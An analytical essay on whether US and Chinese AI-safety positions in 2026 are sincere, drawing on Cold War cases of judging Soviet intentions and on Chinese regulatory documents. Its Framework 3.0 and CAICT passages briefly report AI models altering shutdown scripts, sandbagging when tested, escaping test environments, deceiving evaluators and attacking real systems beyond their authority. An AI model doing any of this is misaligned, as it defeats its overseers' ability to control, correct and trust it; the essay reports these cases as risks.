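Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described Beijing's difficulty to the Associated Press by asking what safety cooperation looks like if Washington wants it while restricting China's access to computing power.

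Chinese critics also point to Anthropic's financial interests. Its plans for a stock market listing that might value it at about $2 trillion came out the day before the essay. Global Times lists Anthropic's recent computing deals, including $35 billion with the cloud company Lambda, $45 billion with Nscale and more than $100 billion over ten years with Amazon. Many Americans drew similar conclusions. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, called the proposal regulatory capture, meaning that big companies wanted rules their smaller competitors couldn't afford to follow. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and objected to letting the industry regulate itself even if Amodei's concern was real.

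The spending is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic needs computers to serve its customers as well as to train new models, and Amodei had said that pacing didn't mean an end to training. A better test is whether the company held back work it could have done. It had not in September, but at the end of November it announced two restraints. According to Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one and would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

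These are small sacrifices. The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants in law, outsiders would struggle to confirm either restraint, and Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. But six weeks is a real loss to a company whose main American rivals are level with it, and it slightly reduces the American lead over China. It also counts against the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua's prediction, quoted in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), that no company would actually slow down.

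The charge also doesn't easily explain warnings from people who gain nothing by them. Coxon quit one of the most valuable companies in the world, just before its listing, to say that the danger was real. He may have kept shares, so it is hard to tell how much he gave up, but someone helping to market the company would hardly have accused it of gambling with lives. Altman said that weekend that OpenAI would not go public this year because it had too much safety work to do. He could have had other reasons, but the delay doesn't fit the theory that American executives talk about danger to sell shares.

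Baruch also spoke for his president, whereas Amodei's president turned him down within two days. If the slowdown was an American scheme against China, the American government was not part of it. Qi's experts reply that calls to slow down and calls to press on are both ways of containing China. On that view, nothing an American could say about the speed of AI would count as evidence of good intentions. American officials have often applied the same kind of bad-faith model to Moscow and Beijing.

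The experts have a better argument available, which is to look at what has happened to each part of the plan.

| What Amodei asked for | Who would bear most of the cost | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside AI companies | American companies | Anthropic has begun; the White House has encouraged others |
| Limits on the pace of progress in democracies | American companies | No law; Anthropic has announced its own delays |
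| Coordination with China | Both countries | A dialogue and an incident channel, but no limits |
| No sales of powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China | Chinese developers and American sellers | Some chip sales licensed; controls tightened in November |
| Action on smuggling, remote access and distillation | Chinese developers | New restrictions on rented chips abroad; a government warning about distillation |

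The restrictions on China have progressed further than the restraints on American companies. Washington was already moving that way before Amodei wrote, so this is weak evidence about his motives. But a Chinese official who judges the plan by its results so far will mostly see the part directed against China.

Of the four kinds of government described earlier, Amodei most resembles the frightened opportunist. There is good evidence that people at Anthropic are afraid of AI, including sacrifices some of them have made, and Amodei also uses the danger to argue for policies that would help his company and his country. Chinese critics have shown the opportunism but not that the fear is fake, and several of them don't claim it is.

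Shultz points out that Amodei made a related mistake about China. Amodei contrasted careful American companies with Chinese projects that would take the risks, and so implied, without evidence, that people in China don't worry about losing control of AI.

### What Beijing's refusal implies

American critics say China wants the United States to slow down. In September the heads of the leading American AI companies offered to slow down, and the official Chinese response was to complain about fearmongering. At first sight this is strong evidence against the critics, because a government that wanted a slowdown should have welcomed the offer.

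Because the essay also supported chip controls, Beijing's response is a poor test of whether China wanted an American slowdown. Beijing could not endorse the essay without seeming to accept that Chinese AI was a grave danger and that Washington should cut off its supply of chips. Even a government that badly wanted a slowdown might have refused to do that.

Invented numbers illustrate how much evidence is lost. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 30 percent chance that China's main aim is to slow the United States. She thinks a government with that aim would have rejected Amodei's package 50 percent of the time, and a government without it 80 percent of the time. The rejection should lower her estimate to about 21 percent. Now suppose the companies had offered to slow down and said nothing about chips, and she thinks a government with that aim would reject the offer only 10 percent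 of the time, and a government without it 60 percent of the time. A rejection would then lower her estimate from 30 percent to about 7 percent.

Beijing could have accepted the half of the proposal it was supposed to want, the slowdown. Guo could have welcomed the companies' promise to slow down and condemned the export controls in the next sentence. That would have embarrassed Trump ten days before Xi's visit to the White House, without China conceding anything. State newspapers could have pressed the companies to keep their promise. Instead they told readers that the slowdown was insincere and quoted analysts who thought it would never happen, which was unlikely to encourage it. The most likely explanation is that Chinese officials cared much more about chips and China's standing than about the speed of American laboratories. They may also not have believed the offer.

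The third step of the plan gave Beijing another reason for caution. Amodei wanted any global agreement to limit the pace of China's AI development too, which would cancel much of what Chinese companies could gain from an American slowdown. Xi has asked for safeguards and human control, and he repeated those requests in Washington that month. Those measures would let Chinese laboratories continue much as they are.

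IFP suggests that the two governments instead start by using their AI dialogue to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in capabilities and prepare ways to verify them. That would remove one Chinese objection, that Americans write the rules. The export controls would remain, however, and Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, thinks they could make matters more dangerous. He argues that if Chinese leaders believed an overwhelming American lead was about to become permanent, they might act against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI before that happened. Amodei thinks a large American lead would leave room to be careful, but the Chinese government could see it as a reason to hurry.

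## How Washington judged Soviet offers it did not trust

An American official with a bad-faith model of the Soviet Union saw even its friendly acts as evidence of hostility. He could acknowledge each concession and attribute it to trickery or weakness. Between 1985 and 1989, several senior officials did this while the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, scrapped missiles, withdrew from Afghanistan and cut his army.

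### Holsti's count of Dulles's statements

The model comes from a study of John Foster Dulles, US secretary of state from 1953 to 1959. *The belief system and national images* (Holsti, 1962) started from the idea that leaders act on their image of a situation, which may differ from the facts. Their image of another country depends on their wider view of the world.

Holsti drew 3,584 assertions about the Soviet Union from 434 of Dulles's speeches, press conferences and appearances before Congress. The psychologist Charles Osgood had devised the coding method, which hides the name of the thing described so that coders' opinions of it don't affect the scores. The coders rated each assertion on one of four scales.

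| What Dulles was judging | Scale | Assertions |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet policy | Friendly to hostile | 2,246 |
| Soviet capabilities | Strong to weak | 732 |
| Soviet success | Satisfied to frustrated | 290 |
| The Soviet Union in general | Good to bad | 316 |

Holsti then compared the scores over time. When Dulles described Soviet policy as less hostile, he also described the country as weaker and less successful, and these correlations were strong. His general opinion of the Soviet Union hardly changed, even when he accepted that it was behaving better.

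In May 1956, the Soviet government announced that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men. Dulles said he would rather have those men standing guard than making atomic bombs. A commentator in Taiwan Today attributed a Soviet demobilization of about a million men to "reasons of efficiency", since Soviet industry and farming needed the labor. The commentator also argued, more convincingly, that Moscow could have offered the cut in the London disarmament talks but would then have had to accept inspection.

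*The self-sealing rhetoric of John Foster Dulles* describes a related habit in Dulles's public statements, which was to credit good outcomes to his own efforts and blame bad ones on things he couldn't control. If Moscow softened, American pressure was working, and if it didn't, more pressure was necessary, so no Soviet action could count against the policy.

Holsti's correlations don't prove that Dulles was wrong. The Soviet Union may have been more conciliatory when it was weaker, and Khrushchev did want the labor. But a government can be both weak and sincere, and weakness may give it a lasting reason to keep the peace. If Dulles made a mistake, it was to think he knew enough about Soviet intentions once he had found a selfish motive.

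Public speeches are also an imperfect guide to private beliefs. Ullrich (2014), in *American Perceptions of Destalinisation and Leadership Change in the Soviet Union, 1953-56*, used government archives and found that both Dulles and President Eisenhower continued to see Stalin's successors as Stalinists for three years after his death. Their view began to shift after the Soviet party congress of February 1956, where Khrushchev denounced Stalin, and had changed by the end of the year. Ullrich thinks the main cause of the delay was a fixed idea of what Soviet leaders were like, though domestic politics and relations with allies contributed.

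Jervis thought the evidence from psychology and history overwhelmingly showed that decision-makers fit new information into theories they already hold. He called such theories dangerous but also necessary, because an official without one could not make sense of a Soviet troop cut.

### The test moratorium and the American seismologists

In July 1985, four months after coming to power, Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons on August 6, the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to join. The Reagan administration called this propaganda and said that Moscow could pause without falling behind because it had just finished a series of tests. Instead of joining, the administration invited Soviet experts to watch an American test in Nevada.

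Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times and didn't resume testing until February 26, 1987. The United States conducted more than 20 tests during the moratorium.

A joint halt to testing would have helped Moscow by slowing work on new American weapons, so the original offer was easy to suspect. The extensions are harder to explain as a ploy, because by then Washington had refused to join and Soviet weapons designers were idle while their American rivals kept working. Still, Gorbachev could restart testing at any time, and a government hoping to embarrass Reagan might have thought the goodwill was worth giving up a year and a half of tests.

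Few people in Washington changed their minds. In December 1985 Reagan said he had yet to see a break with past Soviet behavior, according to Yarhi-Milo. National Intelligence Estimates, the intelligence agencies' joint reports, described Gorbachev's arms control initiatives as propaganda. Analysts wrote in 1985 that Moscow wanted arms control to limit American modernization, and in 1986 that its main motive was fear of the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for a missile shield.

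Moscow also made a concession on monitoring. A dispute over how many inspections to allow had helped to prevent a complete test ban in 1963. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to install seismometers near each country's main test site. By July American seismologists were working near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, a closed area where the Soviet Union had exploded its first nuclear bomb.

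The Americans had no Soviet explosions to record during the moratorium, and once testing resumed the Soviet authorities made them switch off their instruments during tests. The Americans could still study how well shock waves traveled through the local rock, which would help them detect small explosions from far away. The Reagan administration preferred to measure tests with a cable buried beside the bomb.

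Moscow had gone some way to meet the American objection about verification. But better monitoring couldn't have settled the matter, because the administration also said that the United States had to keep testing for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons. A suspicious Soviet official might have concluded that Washington had never been serious about verification either.

### The missile treaty and the withdrawal from Afghanistan

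On December 8, 1987, Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The Soviet Union had to destroy exactly 1,000 more missiles than the United States. It also had to let American inspectors visit its missile bases at short notice and station themselves outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in the Urals, for up to 13 years. Soviet inspectors got the same rights at a plant in Utah.

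This was close to what Reagan had proposed in 1981, when many people thought he had chosen terms that Moscow was bound to reject. Caspar Weinberger, his defense secretary until that November, later acknowledged that Gorbachev had dropped every demand he had called non-negotiable. Weinberger still denied that the treaty or the withdrawal from Afghanistan meant the Soviet Union "has given up its long-term aggressive designs". Yarhi-Milo found that his view never changed. As late as 2002, he pointed out that Gorbachev was still a committed Communist.

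The intelligence estimates barely changed either. In late 1987, analysts wrote that Gorbachev was pursuing communism through a deceptive show of accommodation that would win friends in poorer countries. They also judged that the treaty did not reduce the Soviet ability to wage nuclear war. This was reasonable on technical grounds, since Moscow kept thousands of long-range warheads, but it was little help in understanding why Gorbachev had signed. Two weeks before the signing, Robert Gates, the CIA's deputy director, wrote a memo called "Gorbachev's Gameplan: The Long View". Gates clashed repeatedly with Secretary of State George Shultz, who had little confidence in the agencies' reports on the Soviet Union.

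Reagan and Shultz began to change their minds during 1987, partly because of Gorbachev's terms on missiles, but were fully persuaded only in 1988. In February Gorbachev publicly confirmed that Soviet troops would leave Afghanistan, and the withdrawal began that spring. Shultz thought the withdrawal broke the principle that Moscow never let go of a country it controlled. At a party conference that summer, Gorbachev proposed competitive elections with secret ballots, term limits and independent courts. Jack Matlock, by then ambassador in Moscow, thought this was close to a revolution.

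An American hawk could explain the missile treaty as a way to get American missiles out of Europe, but term limits for Soviet officials were much harder to explain as a foreign-policy ploy.

### The troop cuts and Scowcroft's "peace offensive"

Gorbachev told the United Nations on December 7, 1988, that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000, about a tenth of their strength, whatever the West did. He would withdraw 50,000 troops from Eastern Europe and remove 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery systems and 800 combat aircraft from Soviet forces in Europe.

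Documents published by the National Security Archive (2008), a research group at George Washington University, show that American intelligence was unprepared. In an estimate finished about two weeks earlier, analysts wrote that Moscow preferred mutual cuts and that any deal might take years. They thought Moscow might withdraw some troops from Hungary for political effect. They warned that it might describe a reorganization as a cut even if the real purpose was to make units fight better.

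As Gorbachev spoke, three CIA analysts were testifying to the Senate Intelligence Committee in a closed hearing. Douglas MacEachin, who ran the agency's office of Soviet analysis, dismissed a "totally unfounded story of very large cuts". News of the cut arrived during the hearing. MacEachin had expected Gorbachev to move resources away from the military but had underestimated the size of the cut. He told the senators that if his office had forecast a cut of 500,000 a week earlier, "we would have been told we were crazy". The office had struggled to have even a forecast of 50,000 to 60,000 taken seriously.

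Gorbachev was taking a risk at home. When he described his plan to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, on November 3, the defense minister was present and Gorbachev left out the numbers. His adviser Anatoly Chernyaev warned him to expect opposition from the armed forces, because many officers would have to retire early or move into temporary housing. Their resentment contributed to the attempted coup against Gorbachev in August 1991. If he had only wanted applause in New York, he could have chosen a gesture that angered fewer people at home.

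On January 22, 1989, two days after George H. W. Bush became president, his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, said on television that the Cold War was not over. He thought Gorbachev wanted to make trouble in the Western alliance and had decided that a "peace offensive" would work better than his predecessors' bluster. A reply in the Los Angeles Times' *Cold War Is Not Over* accused the White House of clinging to the hope that the Soviet Union would go bankrupt first.

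In his memoirs Scowcroft described the UN speech as "largely rhetorical" and called Gorbachev a master at creating "enervating atmospheres". He therefore ruled out an early summit, which he thought would only give Gorbachev a propaganda victory, according to The National Interest's *George Bush and the Spring of 1989*. Bush ordered a review of policy toward the Soviet Union, and Gates became Scowcroft's deputy.

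That February, the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Team Talks Cold War Tactics as Gorbachev Tries a New Contest* described the official analysis as critics understood it. In this account, Gorbachev had shelved his expansionist ambitions only because of Reagan's military buildup and the state of the Soviet economy, and he was buying time while he lulled the West. This reasoning repeated Dulles's pattern of treating better behavior as evidence of weakness and of successful American pressure.

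The Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media's *CIA National Intelligence Estimate* describes factions within the administration that disagreed over how to deal with Moscow. In that estimate, issued in April, the analysts agreed about the next few years but disagreed over whether the change would last.

| Who | When their view changed | What seems to have changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Shultz | 1987 to mid-1988 | The missile treaty, Afghanistan, political reform, trust in the Soviet foreign minister |
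| Reagan | 1987 to mid-1988 | The same events, and his meetings with Gorbachev |
| Intelligence estimates | From mid-1989 | Mainly evidence about Soviet forces |
| Bush | During 1989 | The policy review, then events in Eastern Europe |
| Weinberger | Never | Nothing |

The dates for when the intelligence agencies changed their assessment are, if anything, too early. Yarhi-Milo notes that five days after the Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, the agencies issued an estimate that still described the Warsaw Pact's intentions as hostile and warned of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe.

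### What leaders and intelligence services notice

Yarhi-Milo compared three explanations of how governments judge a rival's long-term intentions. In the first, they watch for actions that require sacrifice, such as leaving a foreign war, and in the second, they watch the rival's military strength. In her own explanation, selective attention, different people in the same government watch different things.

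She found only moderate support for the theory of costly signals in Gorbachev's case, which should have been the easiest because he sent so many. Reagan and Shultz did respond to costly signals, but they also gave great weight to gestures that required almost no sacrifice from Moscow. Reagan had privately given Gorbachev lists of people who wanted to leave the Soviet Union, and was impressed when some of them received exit permits. He said their four summit meetings had persuaded him that Gorbachev was sincere. Shultz believed Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze when he privately promised in September 1987 that Soviet troops would leave Afghanistan.

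Intelligence analysts judged Soviet intentions mostly by what they knew best, Soviet weapons. They could count tanks and missiles and track the totals over the years. But they overestimated Soviet forces in the 1980s, and so overstated Soviet hostility too. Even an accurate count would have shown a change of policy late, because an army takes months to carry out a cut after a leader decides on it.

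In her 2014 book, which she discussed in a *Princeton Alumni Weekly* Q&A, Yarhi-Milo adds that leaders often ignore their own experts. Reagan relied on personal meetings instead, which helped him, but the same approach had misled Neville Chamberlain. The British prime minister met Hitler in September 1938 and wrote that he seemed to be a man "who could be relied upon when he had given his word", but German troops occupied Prague six months later.

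Yarhi-Milo does not try to establish which observers were right, so her findings don't show whether officials should trust their personal impressions of a leader or a count of his missiles. The two episodes suggest that a good impression is safer to rely on when something else supports it. Chamberlain had only Hitler's word, but by the time Reagan called Gorbachev a friend, American inspectors had a treaty right to visit Soviet missile bases.

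### Whether the caution was reasonable

Scowcroft had better reasons to doubt Gorbachev than a fixed image of the enemy. In a 1999 interview, published in the Miller Center's *What We Sought in Eastern Europe* (2025), he recalled asking himself whether Gorbachev was "for real". The old men of the Kremlin had chosen Gorbachev, surely not expecting him to overturn their system, and Scowcroft wondered whether they had been right. His question was sensible because a system that selects its leaders for loyalty will rarely produce a reformer, so anyone who appears to be one deserves scrutiny.

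Gorbachev might also have fallen from power, as he nearly did in the August 1991 coup, and a successor could have reversed much of what he had done. Some of the suspicion was justified, since the secret Soviet biological weapons program continued throughout these years.

The skeptics also argue that pressure produced the change, and Gorbachev's own words lend this some support. In the November 1988 Politburo discussion that the National Security Archive published, he said the Soviet Union was spending more than twice as much as the United States on its military. He feared that publishing the figures would destroy his new foreign policy. So he was under strain and was hiding from the public how heavily armed his country was, but he was also trying to disarm it.

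Pressure can't be the whole explanation, because it was just as strong in 1983, when Yuri Andropov responded to the new American missiles by walking out of the talks. Scowcroft came to a similar view. In the Atlantic Council's *Brent Scowcroft on the fall of the Berlin Wall*, an interview 20 years after the wall fell, he gave Gorbachev's personality as the main reason for the timing, and he thought the Cold War would have lasted beyond 1989 under another hardliner. Most likely, economic trouble gave any Soviet leader a reason to retreat, and Gorbachev chose to do it by making real concessions.

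How much harm this caution did is also in dispute. The National Security Archive argues that Bush lost at least a year of deep arms cuts. The two countries didn't sign START, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, until July 1991, and Chernyaev called 1989 "the lost year". But the Reagan administration had failed to finish the same treaty in 1988, partly because the US Navy objected to limits on its cruise missiles, so Bush's review probably accounts for only part of the delay. Waiting left the United States in no greater danger, though that was partly luck, since nobody could have known that Gorbachev would stay in power until 1991.

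### Acceptance and refusal in the AI debate

Someone with a bad-faith model may treat both a rival's agreement and its refusal as evidence of hostility. Probability theory doesn't allow this. What an official believes today has to equal the average of what she would believe after each possible answer, weighted by how likely each answer is:

**belief now = (belief if China accepts × chance it accepts) + (belief if China refuses × chance it refuses)**

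Suppose an official is 70 percent sure that China is acting in bad faith, and she thinks China is as likely to accept an offer as to refuse it. If a refusal would make her 80 percent sure, an acceptance has to bring her down to 60. If either answer would make her 80 percent sure, she should be 80 percent sure already, and the offer can't test China's good faith.

McGuire comes close to reasoning this way. He thinks China agrees to talks because it wants technology, would refuse serious limits because it hopes to catch up, and would probably break any limits it signed. Each prediction is plausible, and a single motive could explain all three. He would expect China to comply only after "maximum pressure". If it did, he would credit the pressure, as Dulles did, and would learn little about whether Chinese leaders fear AI.

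Some Chinese commentators judge Washington the same way. *Global Times*, for example, called the American dispute over a slowdown in September 2026 "not real conflict" because its experts saw containment in both positions. The habit is older than the AI race. Yarhi-Milo quotes a report from Barack Obama's first term which said that Beijing saw American policy as a "sophisticated ploy to frustrate China's growth".

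People who trust Beijing can make the opposite mistake. An American who treats every Chinese speech about human control as a promising sign and every complaint about chips as ordinary diplomacy holds a good-faith model that is just as hard to disprove.

The remedy is for each side to say beforehand what would change its mind. The Jerusalem Institute for Strategy and Security argues that any professional intelligence assessment should state plainly what evidence would count against it.

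The new channel for AI incidents offers such a test. Suppose a Chinese laboratory loses control of a model and no outsider notices. If Beijing promptly told Washington, with enough technical detail to be useful and without asking for chips, Americans who think the fear is invented should count that embarrassing admission against their view. If Beijing knew the accident was serious and could spread abroad, but kept quiet until someone else discovered it, Americans who take its warnings at face value should count the silence against theirs. Neither result would settle the matter, since a frightened government may also be too ashamed or disorganized to report an accident.

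Chinese critics could judge the United States the same way. An American report of an accident at Anthropic or OpenAI, sent before the press learned of it, would be hard to explain as marketing.

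## What China does at home about the risks it names abroad

Xi Jinping gave his July 2026 warning about losing control of AI at an international conference, and it would look tactical if Chinese leaders voiced that fear only to foreigners. A ploy aimed at Washington is a weaker explanation if the same fear also shapes China's domestic rules, its budgets and what its officials tell one another, because Americans aren't the main audience for these and the burden falls on Chinese companies.

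MIRI's memo is little help with this test. Every government statement it quotes came from an international meeting, a conversation with a foreign leader or the Foreign Ministry. The one domestic policy it cites, the State Council's 2017 AI plan, appears only in a footnote.

But Chinese leaders have also talked about AI risk at home, and they started before Washington's first broad chip controls. In 2018 Xi told the Politburo to study and prevent the potential risks of AI, a remark that People's Daily quoted again in June 2026. In April 2025 he told the Politburo that China needed laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. He repeated most of that list in Shanghai in July 2026.

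The test has two weaknesses. First, foreigners read Chinese domestic texts, and Beijing knows it. When the minister of state security published an essay on AI in September 2026, an American blogger posted a partial translation the same day, and China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) appeared in English three days later. Second, domestic rules can also serve political control. A government that wants to censor chatbots has to test them before release, whether or not it thinks AI could escape human control. The most useful evidence is therefore a measure that would be of little use to a censor and that requires China to give something up.

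### The security minister's six risks

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, runs China's main civilian intelligence service, which also pursues spies and political opponents at home. He published an essay on September 13 in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The financial website JRJ set out the six risks he described.

| Risk | Chen's examples | Where the danger comes from |
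|---|---|---|
| Political security | Deepfakes, AI-written rumors, automated fake accounts | "Hostile forces" |
| Cyberattacks | Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, which make hacking cheaper | Some countries and organizations |
| Spying and leaks | Chinese users who put sensitive data into foreign AI products | Foreign intelligence services and careless users |
| Unequal development | Export controls, blacklists, closed AI systems | Countries that lead in AI |
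| Social order | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, misuse of personal information | AI systems and the people who run them |
| War | AI in the conflict between Iran and the United States and Israel | Militaries that use AI better than their rivals |

None of the six is loss of control. In most of them, people, often foreigners, use AI to do harm. Social order is the only one where Chen worried mainly about the systems themselves, and he meant biased decisions and unclear responsibility there, not a model that resists being shut down.

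Chen's fear of hostile foreigners is probably real, because he put the Communist Party's political security first, and nobody trying to frighten Americans into a slowdown would open with that. He has also been consistent. In an earlier essay for the same journal, in 2023, he warned of AI-driven "cognitive warfare", as Liu reported in *From AI to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure*. In April 2026 he wrote about threats to China in general for *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal. Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) lists six of those threats, including foreign-backed subversion, espionage and the great powers' contest over technology.

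The essay is much weaker evidence that Chen shares the fear Xi professed in Shanghai. Chen also did not ask for a slower pace. In Cowhig's translation in *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), he called AI "the main arena of global technological competition" and told officials to treat innovation as the primary driving force and security as the baseline. He counted American export controls among the risks of AI, so he could present their removal as a safety measure.

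### What Framework 3.0 asks of Chinese developers

Chinese regulators addressed the Western worry much more directly the next day. On September 14, TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee, published the third version of its AI safety framework, which it had drafted under the CAC's guidance with research institutes and companies.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says in its preface that AI is beginning to improve itself recursively, meaning that AI systems help to build better AI systems. It calls for vigilance over whether the speed and direction of progress might exceed what humans can foresee and control. Two days earlier, Dario Amodei had given much the same reason for slowing down. On the day the framework came out, China's Foreign Ministry responded to him by complaining of fearmongering.

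The drafters described models that had altered shutdown scripts to keep working, deliberately done worse when they detected a test, or broken out of a test environment into real systems. They also listed deceiving evaluators and hiding abilities among the risks. These concerns have little to do with keeping chatbots on the Party line, which suggests that the committee cared about more than censorship.

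The drafters' demands were vaguer. Their principle on loss of control doesn't name any ability at which a company must stop training. It repeats Xi's sentence from Shanghai nearly word for word, so it may reflect obedience as much as alarm. They did want risks graded by how a system is used, how capable it is and how widely it has spread, with stricter measures for higher grades, and they added an appendix on agents. Companies should build safety into a product from design to retirement and prepare for emergencies, according to CCTV News's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). But the same principles make AI innovation the "first priority".

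In an interview for CCTV News's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law acknowledged that the framework was not mandatory but called it a yardstick that regulators could use to judge companies. A Chinese company would be unwise to ignore a document that its regulator supervised, so the framework probably has more force than a summit declaration, though it doesn't require regulators to act.

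The drafters may have had motives besides fear. The official announcement, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), presents the whole series as carrying out the Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic text, and TC260 published the Chinese text and an English translation in one document. An expert commentary on the 2025 version, quoted by the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and official language, said the framework would help "gain international trust in safety and compliance" and so help Chinese AI expand abroad. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* offers a bureaucratic explanation, that the annual updates keep the CAC influential. Like Chen, the drafters also counted export controls as a supply-chain risk.

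These motives explain why China publishes a framework every year and why foreigners can read it, but they explain the passages on shutdown and deception less well. Chinese companies selling chatbots abroad gain little when their government describes models that deceive their testers.

### The rules that bind

China's first binding rules for AI companies concerned speech. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), providers must pass a review before release by showing that their models uphold "core socialist values", avoid discrimination, and are adequately transparent and reliable.

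According to Sheehan, regulators later used the same tools for other purposes. They now require labels on AI-generated content, apply strict rules to companion chatbots and are developing safeguards for agents. He calls the result the world's most extensive and detailed regulation of AI, and says it didn't dramatically slow innovation. He means this as praise, and it is evidence against the view of some Americans that safety rules must cripple an industry. But it also makes the rules weak evidence that China fears the risks of AI, since it gave up little to adopt them.

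The system could still matter later, because a regulator that already registers and tests public models can add a test for dangerous abilities more easily than a government starting from nothing.

Carnegie's scholars have found that Beijing's concerns about AI are gradually changing. In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety, in a passage about public safety rather than content. This was the first direct reference of that kind in such a senior document, according to an interview with the China Media Project. A month later, *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) judged that safety had become a higher priority for Beijing but was still bound up with geopolitical competition. In October 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found that a new standards roadmap showed growing concern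 about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control. If these concerns were only a ploy for summits, China would not have needed to include them in its technical standards work.

Officials also admit at home that their testing falls short. Wang Zhiwei, who works at a technical center under the CAC, told CCTV News that China urgently needed routine professional testing of models' safety guardrails. In October, Hu Naying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, wrote in Xinhua's *AI越界警示* (2026) that methods for evaluating high-risk autonomous abilities still needed work. CAICT had rerun some of the tests that alarmed Western companies. Hu reported that some frontier models had exceeded their authority and attacked real systems under certain conditions, but cautioned that this didn't prove AI was generally out of control.

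These admissions are more persuasive than a speech about human control because they embarrass the regulators who make them and describe practical gaps that a government using safety only as a slogan would have no reason to look for.

### The association and the laboratories

China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). It is a coalition rather than an agency, and its members include the Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* explains that forming a coalition spared the government from choosing among rival institutions. The article also describes CnAISDA's resources as limited. China's new plan for data centers, by comparison, is worth $295 billion.

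Some of the association's leaders are clearly worried, including Xue Lan, Yi Zeng and the prominent computer scientist Andrew Yao. Yao said in 2025 that large models would deceive people once they became intelligent enough. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) called the association's creation a pivotal moment for Chinese governance of frontier AI, though they expected the association to face substantial difficulties at home.

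The association may already have lost influence. Geopolitechs predicted that the World AI Cooperation Organization, then only a plan, would replace it as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. If the prediction is right, Beijing is moving AI safety from a group of scientists to a diplomatic body, which would support the view that it treats safety mostly as foreign policy.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory does the most relevant technical work. In July 2025 it published a risk framework with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety firm, and tested leading models for dangers such as self-replication and strategic deception. It reported that no model had crossed its "red lines", although some reasoning models had reached the warning zone for deception or self-replication. This work took time that the researchers could have spent building better models, but the results didn't oblige any company to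 hold a model back.

Companies reveal less and have published few test results. *AI Safety in China #24*, an issue of Concordia's newsletter, reports that a major state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. The think tank also acknowledged that artificial general intelligence, or AI as capable as people at most tasks, might escape control, but it ranked this risk as a medium-to-low priority because it thought it unlikely in the near term.

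That ranking suggests a reason for the gap between China's warnings and its rules. Officials can believe a danger is real without thinking it is urgent, particularly if their own companies are months behind the models that would cause it first.

### AI Plus, open models and the army

While regulators write about agents that break their limits, the rest of the government is promoting their widespread use. In August 2025 the State Council launched "AI Plus", a plan to spread AI through science, industry, consumer goods, welfare, government and foreign cooperation. The plan sets a target of 70 percent adoption for smart devices, agents and similar applications by 2027, and 90 percent by 2030. According to Chen, more than 500 million people in China were using AI products by June 2026.

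Alex Colville of the China Media Project treats the 70 percent target as evidence that China does less about AI safety than it says. He argues that Chinese leaders see AI mainly as a way to raise the country's standing. He expects local governments and companies to neglect safety to meet a target, as provinces neglected environmental rules during the boom of the 1990s and 2000s. He also found that leading Chinese models had weaker safeguards against dangerous requests than OpenAI's.

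Colville cites Hello, a bike-sharing company that moved into self-driving cars in June 2025 and planned to have 70,000 of them by 2027. Within months, one of its test cars ran over two pedestrians in Hunan, although China already had safety standards for such vehicles. One company's accident is poor evidence about a whole government, and American self-driving cars have also hit people. Colville's historical point is stronger, that efforts to meet the Chinese central government's targets have often undermined its rules.

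However, a government can adopt AI without building more dangerous models, and it could sensibly put today's AI into hospitals while fearing what a much more capable system might do. The plan conflicts with the framework mainly over agents. TC260 warned that agents' errors could spread from computer networks into the physical world, while the State Council wants many more agents in factories and government offices.

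Open-source AI is a better test of how much China will give up. Once a company has released a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and anyone can remove the model's safeguards. TC260's framework acknowledges this, and Sheehan and Singer found the same worry in the standards roadmap. A frightened government could require companies to keep their most capable models closed. That would hurt China badly, because its companies win users abroad with open models, and it would do little to slow the United States. Beijing has instead promised to deepen open-source cooperation with the world. A reversal would certainly be awkward now that Xi has made a public commitment, though Colville goes too far in thinking it impossible.

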